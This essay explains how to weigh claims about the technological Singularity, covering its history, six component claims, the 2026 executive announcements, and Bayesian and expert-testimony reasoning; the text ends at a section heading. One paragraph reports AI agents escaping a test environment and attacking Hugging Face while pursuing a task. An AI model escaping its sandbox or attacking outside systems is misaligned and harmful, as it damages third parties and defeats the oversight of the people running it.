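# How to weigh sound and speculative claims about machine intelligence and the Singularity

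## What the Singularity claims say and who makes them

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point or period when machine-driven progress becomes so fast that human affairs change in ways no one can predict. In the best-known account, people build a machine that designs machines better than they can, that machine designs a better one, and the process continues until it produces superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The idea has circulated since the 1950s among mathematicians, science fiction writers and roboticists, who have never agreed on exactly what it predicts. In 2026 the heads of several technology companies announced that the Singularity had begun. Critics disagreed, and much of the dispute is about what the word means.

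Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), discussed the books of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec in a 2007 interview with the magazine *American Scientist*. He called the books "an intimate mixture of rubbish and good ideas" and said that the rubbish and the good ideas were very hard to separate because both men were smart. Kurzweil, for example, presents charts of computing speed that anyone can check alongside forecasts of humans merging with their computers. Checking the charts doesn't show whether the forecasts are right.

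By 2023 Hofstadter had changed his mind about a large part of this. In Kim's podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter*, he said he had once expected anything like a human mind to be hundreds of years off, with machines slowly approaching the human level but never passing it. Then programs beat the best players at chess and Go, got better at translation, and began to answer hard questions in ordinary language. He now thought that machines might soon far surpass humanity. Part of him expected this in five years, part of him in twenty, and part of him had no idea when. He still saw flaws in the chatbots of the day, and mentioned a "proof" by ChatGPT that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false when n = 1.

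Two years later, in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, the science writer John Horgan (2025) asked Hofstadter whether he took the Singularity seriously. Hofstadter said it was very possible but that he was not sure, and he gave no time frame. He also recalled an essay from about 1993, "Who will be we, in 2493?", on whether humanity's machine successors would count as "us". A few years later he changed the date to 2093, and by 2025 he was wondering about 2033.

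This reversal deserves some weight, because Hofstadter hated the conclusion and had believed the opposite for most of his career. But his testimony is about how machines compare with minds. He did not argue in either interview that machines will take over AI research, or explain why progress should keep producing more progress, and those are the parts of the story that are hardest to judge. He also did not take back what he had said about the books. He changed his mind because he watched programs do things he had thought out of reach, and he did not credit anyone's charts.

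### Where the idea came from

The mathematician John von Neumann is the first person known to have talked about a "singularity" in technological progress. We know of his remark only through his colleague Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled a conversation about technology and human life changing ever faster, as if approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. Ulam's sentence doesn't mention thinking machines. The term comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops being well behaved. For example, 1/(T − t) grows without limit as t approaches T. Exponential growth has no singularity, because a quantity that doubles every year is still finite in every year, and no point on its curve is special.

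In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow that would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. A machine that outperforms everyone at most intellectual activities but falls short at a few would not meet his definition.

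Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence in a 1983 magazine piece and gave the idea its lasting form in a 1993 essay. He argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster and will include creating still greater intelligences at shorter and shorter intervals. His thinking came partly from writing novels. No author can write a convincing character who is smarter than any human, and Vinge thought people forecasting the future had the same problem. Besides AI, he thought computer networks, close links between people and computers, or improvements to human biology might produce such intelligence.

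Kurzweil adopted the word in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and forecast human-level AI around 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. He based these dates on charts of exponential growth and repeated them in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He also changed the predicted outcome for humans. In his version, as the journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) points out in *Welcome to the singularity*, humans keep up with the machines by merging with computers through nanotechnology and brain-computer interfaces, which takes them past the limits of their bodies and brains.

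### Three versions that conflict

By 2007 the word "Singularity" covered such different ideas that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, sorted them into schools in an essay called *Three Major Singularity Schools*. The first is accelerating change, the view that technology helps create more technology, so change speeds up along smooth curves that a careful forecaster can extend to say roughly when things will arrive. Kurzweil is the obvious example. The second is Vinge's event horizon, the view that nobody today can say what the world will look like once minds smarter than ours exist, because you would have to be as smart as such a mind to predict what it will do. The third is Good's intelligence explosion, in which smarter minds make still smarter minds in a runaway process that doesn't necessarily follow a smooth curve.

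Yudkowsky argued that the modest forms of these ideas support one another while the strong forms contradict one another. Suppose someone extends the present trend in computer chips to the year 2099. In Vinge's view, that forecast is useless from the day machines pass human intelligence. In Good's view, it is too low, because the trend comes from human engineers working at human speed, and progress should speed up once better designers take over. If the curve instead stays smooth through the arrival of such machines, Kurzweil was right and the strong forms of the other two views were wrong. Another twenty years of the same trend would therefore support one version of the Singularity and could well be evidence against another.

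Amnon Eden, a computer scientist who co-edited the 2012 collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, looked for what the versions of the Singularity claim share. His definition requires acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence together. Fast growth that people adapt to as it comes doesn't qualify, because it lacks discontinuity. A nuclear war would be a discontinuity, but it would involve neither acceleration nor superintelligence. Requiring all three makes the definition useful when somebody announces that the Singularity has arrived, because one can ask which part is missing.

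### The six component claims

The usual argument for expecting the Singularity depends on six claims, and different evidence is relevant to each.

1. Computing power keeps growing exponentially. Kurzweil's charts are the standard example. Moravec reasoned the same way in 1988, when he predicted that the computing power needed for human-level AI would be available before 2010 if the rate of improvement held.

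2. Machines can match people at most intellectual work. Hofstadter accepted this in principle all along; his reversal was about how far away it was. Kurzweil's 2029 forecast is the same claim with a date on it.

3. Machines can do AI research with little human help. Good got this for free, by counting the design of machines among the things his machine does better than anyone. Others now pursue it directly. The former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean and several colleagues left to start Discovery Loop, a company that plans to point an automated research system at its own AI designs first, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*.

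4. This speeds up AI progress. Here the example is Vinge's, with each new intelligence arriving after a shorter wait than the last.

5. The speed-up sustains itself. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. If every improvement leads on average to k further improvements of the same size, then one improvement leads to 1 + k + k² + … in total. With k at 0.5 the total is 2, and with k at 0.9 it is 10. From k = 1 upward there is no limit. So AI can speed up AI research, even by a lot, and the process can still die out.

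6. It soon yields superintelligence and transforms the world. Good's phrase about leaving human intelligence far behind covers the first half. For the second half there is a recent figure from Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. He told finance officials in October 2026 that one of the company's internal models put US output at a potential $44 trillion by 2030, almost 50% above the current level. That figure, in Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), assumes that the technology keeps improving.

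The first claim on this list can be true and the last one false, though people who find the case convincing tend to slide from one to the other. Chips could keep getting faster for decades without anyone finding out how to make them do a scientist's job. Or machines could do the research, but the remaining problems could get harder faster than the machines get better. Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer and neuroscience researcher who doubts the Singularity, grants that machines could improve machines but denies that this would lead to an explosion. He argued that a self-improving machine will run into limits on how big and fast computers can be, and "we'd just get there a bit faster". Even superintelligence inside a laboratory would not guarantee that the last claim is true, because companies have to redesign their work, and governments and courts move at their own pace.

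A later claim on the list can also come true before an earlier one, or without it. Machines might become good at AI research before they match people at most other work, since AI research is only one kind of work and much of it is programming. Better software could also carry progress for some time after chips stopped improving. Still, evidence for one claim supports the next only if an argument connects them, so fifty years of excellent data on computing power don't by themselves support the other claims.

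Several other predictions are associated with the Singularity but are not among the six claims. Moravec expected people to move their minds into machines, and Kurzweil expects people to live radically longer and merge with computers. Kahn notes that both Vinge and Kurzweil thought AI would eventually become self-aware and perhaps conscious. Musk, among others, promises material abundance. Good's argument doesn't depend on any of these predictions, so doubts about mind uploading or immortality are not reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion. The one complication is the scenario in economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), where scanned human minds run on computers, possibly before any other superintelligent AI exists. Uploading matters to the argument there because it is a route to fast machine research.

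### The announcements of 2026

Elon Musk wrote in January 2026 that "we have entered the singularity". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and compares the remark with his earlier writing. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", Altman argued that the takeoff had started and that the change would be gradual, with each new ability soon becoming routine. He still held that view in July 2026, when he described the transition as part of "one crazy exponential" with no single decisive tipping point.

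Altman's account keeps little of the older idea. A plain exponential has no singular point, and a change that daily life absorbs gradually has no discontinuity. By Eden's definition, Altman was describing acceleration, perhaps with superintelligence on the way. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts this gradual picture with an unmistakable break, after which nobody can predict technological progress, and attributes the idea of the break to Kurzweil. That idea fits Vinge better, because Kurzweil dates events sixteen years after human-level AI, which would be odd if he thought prediction had stopped working by then.

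Musk means something different. When he repeated his claim in the summer, Axios quoted his reason, that AI was "already superhuman at many things". That is true, but Good's machine had to be superhuman at everything, whereas even a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, made this reply at length in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He complained that none of the executives had said what they meant, and then tried the available definitions one at a time. He argued that humans have not merged with computers, and that technology has not escaped human control because people can still shut it off. To test Good's definition, he used a list of ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, which he had drawn up for a bet, and counted at most two that current systems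 could manage. He scored the list himself, before OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October. But his argument from Good doesn't depend on the exact count, since a machine that fails even a few of the ten is not ultraintelligent in Good's sense. His other main evidence, employers who rehire people after boasting of replacing them with AI, is weaker because it concerns whether today's tools are worth their cost in a given job, and Good made no claim about that.

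The question of control came up because, that same month, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a singularity an AI would have to set its own goals and sustain itself as well as escape. These agents were still trying to finish a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down. Jackson's criteria are sensible ones to check in an AI system, but they add another definition of the singularity. Good and Vinge were writing about intelligence and its effect on progress, and a machine could meet Good's standard while pursuing only the goals that people gave it.

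Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more careful and said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". Marcus called that "safer", and it is, because Hassabis put the Singularity in the future without specifying when. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers to talk about "the AI exponential", which at least specifies the kind of growth he means. Axios reported in August that the industry had not reached full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly help to build better successors with minimal human guidance. People still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computers. On that account, the third claim did not yet hold, and nobody could observe the fifth.

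The use of "singularity" furthest from Good's idea came from outside the AI industry. Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told their investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on January 1. They conceded that the term was vague and perhaps overworked, and based their claim on a break in long-run trends, above all a sharp rise in the creation of new firms, according to Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1*. Kahn reports that incorporations through Stripe's own service more than doubled, and new sign-ups rose 50% in a year. These increases may be early signs of an economy changing quickly, but they could be just as large if AI tools made it easy to start a business and no machine ever designed a better machine.

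Clark defined the Singularity in his October lecture to the International Monetary Fund's annual meetings, where he also gave the output figure. He said it is the point at which AI speeds up science and technology so much that humans struggle to keep up, and that 2026 had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, points to proposed solutions of long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed from scratch with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely. He acknowledges being both a narrator of what is happening in AI and an agent behind it. The news account in Report, which drew on Reuters, described the Singularity differently, as AI development outpacing human control.

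Clark quoted Vinge in support, but the quotation shows how much their claims differ. Vinge wrote about what follows when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, while Clark expects faster progress without requiring that intelligence. Clark's claim is easier to test because people can measure whether science speeds up. It could also turn out to be true even if no one ever builds Good's machine.

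## How to weigh a claim whose advocates are only partly reliable

Someone who asks whether to take the Singularity seriously may be asking whether it is worth investigating, whether it has a substantial probability, or whether people should already act on it, say by passing laws. These questions can have different answers, since a claim can be too improbable to act on and still be well worth investigating.

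Suppose a government could prepare for a very fast transition at a cost of $10 billion, and the preparations would save $100 billion if the transition came and nothing if it didn't. At a probability of 5%, the expected saving is $5 billion, so preparing doesn't pay. But suppose a $1 billion study could establish whether the transition was coming. There is a 5% chance that the government would learn that it was, prepare, and come out $90 billion ahead before paying for the study. That is worth $4.5 billion on average, so the study pays. It would still pay at a probability of 1.2%, while preparing without it pays only above 10%. Real studies are never conclusive, so they are worth less than this, but that gap is wide enough that a less conclusive study could still pay when preparing wouldn't.

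The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold roughly this position. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society, but they still want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal. They oppose drastic action against superintelligence because it would do a lot of damage if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. In reply, AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that governments can put off some risks as "speculative", or wait until a risk is immediate before preparing for it. The point about waiting is a good one, because a five-year study is no use if the transition takes three years. People who expect little warning therefore have a reason to prepare before the results are in.

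### Pascal's mugging

Some advocates skip the question of probability and argue that the stakes are so large that even a tiny chance should decide what people do. The standard objection is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky named in 2007 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned into a short dialogue in 2009. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to repay you many times over tomorrow. You put the chance that he is telling the truth at one in a trillion. He then raises his offer to a quadrillion times the contents of the wallet. Anyone who decides only by multiplying the probability by the payoff now has to hand over the wallet, because the expected return is a thousand times its contents.

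The mugger has given no evidence for his powers. He has only named a bigger number, and he can always do that again. The answer depends on the chance that he will deliver, and nobody can judge whether that is one in a trillion or one in a quintillion, even though the expected return differs by a factor of a million between the two. A second stranger could promise the same reward to people who keep their wallets.

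The stakes still matter. Taking them seriously at a probability of 1% or 10% is not a case of Pascal's mugging, and people sensibly insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that in any given year. But the evidence has to support such a probability first, and an advocate can't resolve doubts about the evidence by describing how much is at stake.

### Bayes' rule and a worked example

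Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, and the rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Say you give a claim a 10% chance, and then an enthusiast asserts it. He likes the idea, so you think there is a 90% chance he would assert it if it were true and a 60% chance if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The odds rise from 1:9 to 1.5:9, which is a probability of 1.5/10.5, or about 14%. The table compares this with other evidence, starting from 10% each time.

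| What you learn | Likelihood ratio | New odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One advocate asserts the claim | 1.5 | 1.5 to 9 | 14% |
| Five advocates assert it independently | 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 | 7.6 to 9 | 46% |
| Five advocates assert it because of the same chart | 1.5 | 1.5 to 9 | 14% |
| A result that you can check directly supports it | 20 | 20 to 9 | 69% |

"Independently" means that, whether the claim is true or false, one advocate's assertion doesn't make another's more likely. If all five got their view from the same chart, you have heard one piece of evidence five times. A single strong result that you can check is better evidence than the assertions of even five independent enthusiasts.

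The enthusiast's silence would be more informative than his assertion. He had a 10% chance of staying silent if the claim was true and a 40% chance if it was false, so silence has a ratio of 0.25 and lowers the claim's probability from 10% to under 3%. Similarly, Hofstadter was unlikely to change his mind unless something had impressed him, so the change deserves a higher ratio than a lifelong enthusiast's assertion.

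Nobody has measured the likelihood ratio of a podcast remark, and people also disagree about the starting probability. The rule is still useful because it leads you to ask how likely someone was to say this if it were false, rather than whether you trust them.

### How outsiders can judge experts

Most people can't check an AI company's experiments, so they have to judge the people who report them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five kinds of evidence a novice can use when two experts disagree: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with each, appraisals by people qualified to rate them (including the experts' credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* recommends that policy makers ask much the same questions.

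A novice can't easily use the experts' arguments because they depend on technical statements he can't assess. He may notice, though, that one expert answers every point while the other leaves objections unanswered. Goldman counts this as a modest sign that the first expert knows more. Goldman trusts quick, smooth answers much less, because people can practise them.

Goldman uses Bayes' rule to prove that counting experts is useful only if they are at least partly independent. The combined ratio for two experts is the first one's ratio multiplied by a second factor, which is the chance that the second expert would agree with the first if the claim were true, divided by the chance that he would agree if it were false. A guru's blind follower agrees in both cases, so his factor is 1. A follower who agrees 80% of the time, whether the guru is right or wrong, also adds nothing. But if the second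 expert checks the first one's reasons, and would agree with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.75 if it were false, the factor is 1.2, which raises the 14% in the worked example to about 17%. So agreement counts if the second expert either had separate evidence or would have had a fair chance of catching a mistake.

By this standard, the heads of AI companies are better witnesses than five readers of Kurzweil, because each can see unpublished results from their own laboratory. But they are far from fully independent, since they read the same papers and hire each other's staff.

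Goldman thought that experts' track records might be a novice's best evidence. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. A novice can wait until such answers are obvious, then check which experts got them right beforehand. He should give more credit for correct answers to open questions than to yes-or-no ones, because a lucky guess is less likely. Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI can soon be checked this way, if people can agree on what counts as human-level.

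The test applies to sceptics as well. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of having thought further progress implausible at each new version of GPT since 2019. Alexander was quarrelling with Pinker when he wrote this, so his summary is no substitute for what Pinker wrote at the time. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argues in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that nobody in the early or mid-2000s should have been very confident of a sudden take-off, because its proponents had not yet dealt with many of the possible arguments for a slower one. When people later published such arguments, a number of readers changed their minds. An advocate can therefore lose some credibility before his forecast can be checked, if he was more confident than his arguments justified.

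Some philosophers think this gives novices too much hope. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts have much the same cognitive biases as everyone else, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* rejects Goldman's framing of the problem. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what to do when all the experts may have biases or interests unlike yours. He suspects this is usual, and it is certainly the case with experts on machine intelligence. Goldman admitted that novices will often be stuck, and his method works best for questions that events have already settled.

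It can also be hard to decide what someone is an expert in. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by 2030, and Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the risk at over 10% within ten years. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticizes the press for assuming that the makers of the technology must know best. That criticism is fair for some of the six component claims but not others. People who train AI systems know firsthand whether those systems can do AI research, but they have no special knowledge of how fast hospitals or courts will change, which matters for the claim that AI will soon transform the world.

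### Arguments, authority and being convinced

When you can follow an argument yourself, the person who gives it matters much less. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising statement about rocks. If neither gives an argument, you should believe the geologist. But if both then present full, equally good technical cases and the references check out, the geologist has a small advantage at most.

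Yudkowsky explains this with a chain of causes. The truth of a claim tends to produce good arguments for it, and good arguments tend to convince experts. An expert's belief is evidence because it suggests that a good argument exists. Once you have the argument itself, the belief adds almost nothing:

P(claim true | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim true | argument)

He gives the example of a sprinkler that runs for part of each night and wets the sidewalk whenever it runs. If you know only that it is night, the sidewalk is more likely to be wet. But if you know that the sprinkler is on, the time of day makes no difference. Similarly, once you have checked Kurzweil's data on the price of computing, it doesn't matter whether Kurzweil is a genius or a crank.

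The equation holds exactly only if you know the whole argument, and Yudkowsky concedes that you never quite do. A good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence, and experience can help in judging a step that nobody can reduce to mathematics. Claims about the Singularity involve such steps. Anyone can check a price series, but whether AI research gets harder faster than machines get better at it is partly a matter of judgement, so we still rely partly on authority.

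The rule also assumes that you can tell a good argument from a bad one. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander (2013) doubted that he could do this outside his own subjects. Unorthodox books on ancient history had convinced him, but so had the rebuttals, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that his feeling of conviction was worthless in that field and that he should accept the professors' view.

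Bayes' rule gives the same result. If true arguments convince you 90% of the time and clever false ones 80% of the time, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125. Alexander's caution is sensible for long verbal arguments about what superintelligence would do, since most readers have no practice catching mistakes in them. It is less reasonable for a measurement or a worked calculation. Also, if everybody left surprising arguments to someone else, no one would find the correct ones. People who don't trust their judgement on a question can still support investigation of it.

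### What bad advocates do to a claim

Yudkowsky's *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* (2007) argues against rejecting an idea because foolish people believe it. Bad reasoning doesn't reliably lead to false conclusions. In a later article, which Econlib (2011) quotes, he applied this to flying saucers, arguing that embarrassing people's belief in them isn't evidence against aliens unless aliens would somehow make flying-saucer cults less common.

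One of Econlib's readers objected that the cultists are a good reason to doubt reports of sightings, since the witnesses are probably cultists too. *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* illustrates the same objection with two Mormon archaeologists. One announces evidence that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, and the other announces evidence that Zulus descend from Australian Aborigines. Both claims sound equally odd, but Mormons already have a religious reason to believe the first, so the archaeologist might have made it without good evidence. The Zulu claim is more interesting because nobody had a motive to invent it. If you then learned that a large community believed in the Zulu connection for religious reasons, you would lose interest in that claim too.

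Unreliable advocates can make the testimony for a claim worthless, which returns you to your starting probability. In the worked example, the probability falls from 14% back to 10%, and no lower. It should fall below the starting point in only two cases. If a speaker is wrong more often than chance, his assertion is evidence against the claim, though such people are rare. And if many motivated people have looked hard for evidence and found very little, their failure counts against the claim, as decades of blurry photographs count against flying saucers.

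A founder's faults are even weaker evidence against people who came later. In *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* (2015), Alexander defends the community around Yudkowsky against an article that mostly criticized Yudkowsky himself. He points out that Margaret Sanger's belief in eugenics is a poor criticism of Planned Parenthood today. Likewise, Kurzweil's mistakes are no reason to doubt an economist's model of AI research.

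### Extraordinary claims

David Hume wrote in 1748 that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. Around 1980, the astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the shorter rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, gives this as his first reason for doubting the boldest forecasts about AI. He writes that "crazy things rarely happen," and these forecasts predict the largest and fastest transformation in history within a few years.

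A claim that starts at one in a million needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a million to reach 50%. Ordinary evidence can be that strong. A newspaper that prints last night's lottery numbers reports an event that had perhaps one chance in tens of millions, and readers rightly believe it even if the paper misprints one draw in a thousand. A misprint could have produced any of millions of other combinations, so it was very unlikely to produce that one. Precise, checkable statements can have high ratios for the same reason, but a forecast that AI will "change everything" is too vague to have one. The ratios of independent results multiply, so three results with a ratio of 20 each have a combined ratio of 8,000.

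People disagree more about the starting probability. If you ask how often a society has changed completely within ten years, the Singularity starts with a very low one. But its first few steps look quite ordinary if you ask how often a technical trend that has held for ten years continues for another three. Both questions are reasonable, and Sagan's rule gives no way to choose between them. Under the rule, though, anyone who starts with a very low probability should be able to describe evidence that would raise it.

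### Detailed stories

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group about a suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group's estimates were more than three times as high, although a suspension with an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason. Adding detail makes a story easier to picture and so more convincing, but it can only lower the story's probability.

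Accounts of the Singularity are often detailed, and a detailed account can be unlikely even when each part of it is likely. Suppose an account has six steps, and you give each an 80% chance, assuming that all the earlier steps have happened. The chance of the whole account is then 0.8⁶, or 26%. Williams divides the bold view into three linked claims: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. If you give each of these an 80% chance in the same way, the chance that all three are true is 51%.

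Multiplying probabilities in this way can also mislead. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at 2%. Trump won the nomination. One unlucky forecast proves little, but Yudkowsky used it to illustrate a general mistake. The hurdles were related, so a candidate who had cleared the first four would have been a strong favourite to clear the fifth.

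If you estimate each of six steps at 80% without assuming the earlier ones succeed, the chance that all six succeed could be anywhere from zero to 80%. It is 26% if the steps are independent, and 80% if they all succeed or fail together. The steps towards the Singularity are surely related, since a machine good enough to do AI research would probably be good at much other intellectual work.

Multiplying also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Suppose the six-step story has a 26% chance, and if it fails there is still a 20% chance of reaching the same result another way. The total is 41%. A critic who wants a low number can also get one by dividing the story into smaller steps, because people rarely give any step 99% even when it deserves it. A reasonable check is to also estimate the chance of the outcome directly, by any route, and work out why the two figures differ.

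### The comparison with religion

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Moravec and Kurzweil repeat a pattern from Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world, in which a break in history leads to a perfect world where people have new and better bodies. Eden's *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) mentions two similar critiques from the collection he edited. One is by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, and the other is by Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors, who called belief in the Singularity "fideistic", meaning that it relies on faith. The popular version of the complaint is the phrase "rapture of the nerds". In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan compares Yudkowsky's belief about machines to the geneticist Francis Collins's belief that Jesus rose from the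 dead.

Eden objects that mockery of this kind makes the whole debate seem illegitimate, and that some critics attack the plots of films about killer robots instead of what researchers wrote. He is right that a likeness to religion can't refute a claim, but it is some evidence about how reliable the testimony is. People want to escape death and to live at a turning point in history. If those wishes lead them to predict the Singularity, they would probably predict it whether or not it was coming, and the likelihood ratio of their testimony falls towards 1. The discount should be largest for the predictions that people most want to be true, such as immortality and a world without scarcity, and small for a claim about how much programming a machine can do, since few people strongly wish for that.

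Critics sometimes add that every past prediction of the end of the world has failed. This is a better reason for a low starting probability than the Singularity's resemblance to religious prophecy alone. But it depends on grouping the Singularity with religious prophecies rather than with technical forecasts, some of which came true. One difference is that technical forecasts can specify what people should observe and when. If a forecaster keeps moving the date without explaining what went wrong, the forecast deserves the same low probability as a prophecy.

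### Companies that sell shares

The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* combines the religious complaint with a financial one. It notes that the AI companies would not be "the first cult leaders to profit from predictions of apocalypse", and that a slowdown might give some of them time to increase profits before they go public.

Goldman regards such interests as legitimate evidence even when nobody is lying, because they can also bias a sincere person's judgement. He cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain all of the difference, since companies could be better at choosing promising drugs to study. Still, readers should give a favourable report from a company less weight than one from a non-profit, and a rare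 unfavourable report from a company more weight.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, gives a current example. In early November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic commissioned the report and removed what METR considered the most useful evidence, saying it might help competitors. Anthropic's share offering, which aimed for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, was about two weeks away. The company's explanation may well be true, since it would want to protect such information whether the evidence was strong or weak. But outsiders can't check the argument without that evidence, so they have to rely on METR's reputation and on what METR could see.

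A person's motive is evidence when you are relying on their word and the motive would have led them to say the same thing if it were false. Altman's remark that we are in the singularity is an example. Citing a motive is a fallacy when someone uses it in place of a check they could have made, or to conclude that the claim is false. If a company publishes a mathematical proof and a computer verifies it, the company's interest in its share price has no bearing on whether the proof is correct. Like the discount for bad advocates, a discount for motive can at most return you to what you believed before the person made the claim.

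Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts* points out that a controlled slowdown would help the leading companies by preserving their lead and sparing them expensive research before their share offerings. Critics had already said that boasts about powerful AI and warnings about dangerous AI both bring in investment. Each of these explanations is plausible, but if a company profits from boasting, from warning and from asking for a pause, its interests can't show which of its statements are false. Despite its low opinion of the people raising the alarm, Talking Points Memo sensibly concludes that readers shouldn't dismiss the concerns by reflex and should look at what the programs did.

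The sceptics have interests as well. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) attacks the case for AI catastrophe that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run a company, Mechanize, and say themselves that critics expect its work to destroy the world, so they would benefit if people stopped believing those critics. Yudkowsky and Soares, for their part, have a bestselling book. It is more useful to look for people who speak against their interests, or who gave something up to speak. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on AI won him a Nobel prize, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers more freely. A wish to raise Google's share price doesn't explain his judgement, though it may still be wrong.

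### Direction, speed and scale

Williams calls his own position "responsible AI scepticism". He accepts that AI has improved quickly, and he doesn't believe human abilities depend on anything machines could never copy. He also doesn't treat the advocates as frauds like Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company sold technology that didn't work. He points out that AI verifiably works and that many people who expect superintelligence aren't employed by AI companies. But he doubts that the changes will be as fast or as large as the advocates say.

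According to Williams, the best sceptical arguments show at most that the advocates are wrong about speed and scale, not about direction. Self-improvement may be slower than they expect, superintelligence less powerful and more uneven, and the effects on society more gradual. But Williams knows of no conclusive argument even about speed and scale, so sceptics have to allow that the advocates may be right, and governments should take that possibility into account. In an interview, Mounk's *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, he said that he expects a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution in a much shorter time, and that high confidence about how it will go is hard to justify.

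A claim about direction is always at least as probable as the same claim with a speed added. If AI makes AI research ten times faster within three years, then it makes AI research faster. Evidence can also support the direction strongly while leaving the speed open. Suppose a company reports that AI now writes most of its code, and that this was 90% likely if the world was heading for an intelligence explosion, 90% likely if AI was improving steadily and gradually, and 10% likely if AI was about to stall. The report favors either kind of progress over a stall by a likelihood ratio of 9. The ratio between the explosion and gradual improvement is 1, so the report doesn't help in choosing between them.

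Many of the announcements of 2026 are evidence of this kind. They are good reasons to think the advocates are right about the direction of change, and to investigate further. But a finance minister who agrees with Williams that another Industrial Revolution has begun still needs to know whether it will take five years or forty.

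## Growth curves in computing and what they can predict

Kurzweil predicts how fast technology will advance by extending curves. Some plot measurements of computers, going back to the machines that counted the 1890 US census. Others cover the whole history of life and technology, which nobody can measure as precisely. He draws both kinds on logarithmic scales, where each step up multiplies the quantity by ten and exponential growth appears as a straight line. This makes the less precise charts look as reliable as the computer charts.

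### What a dollar buys

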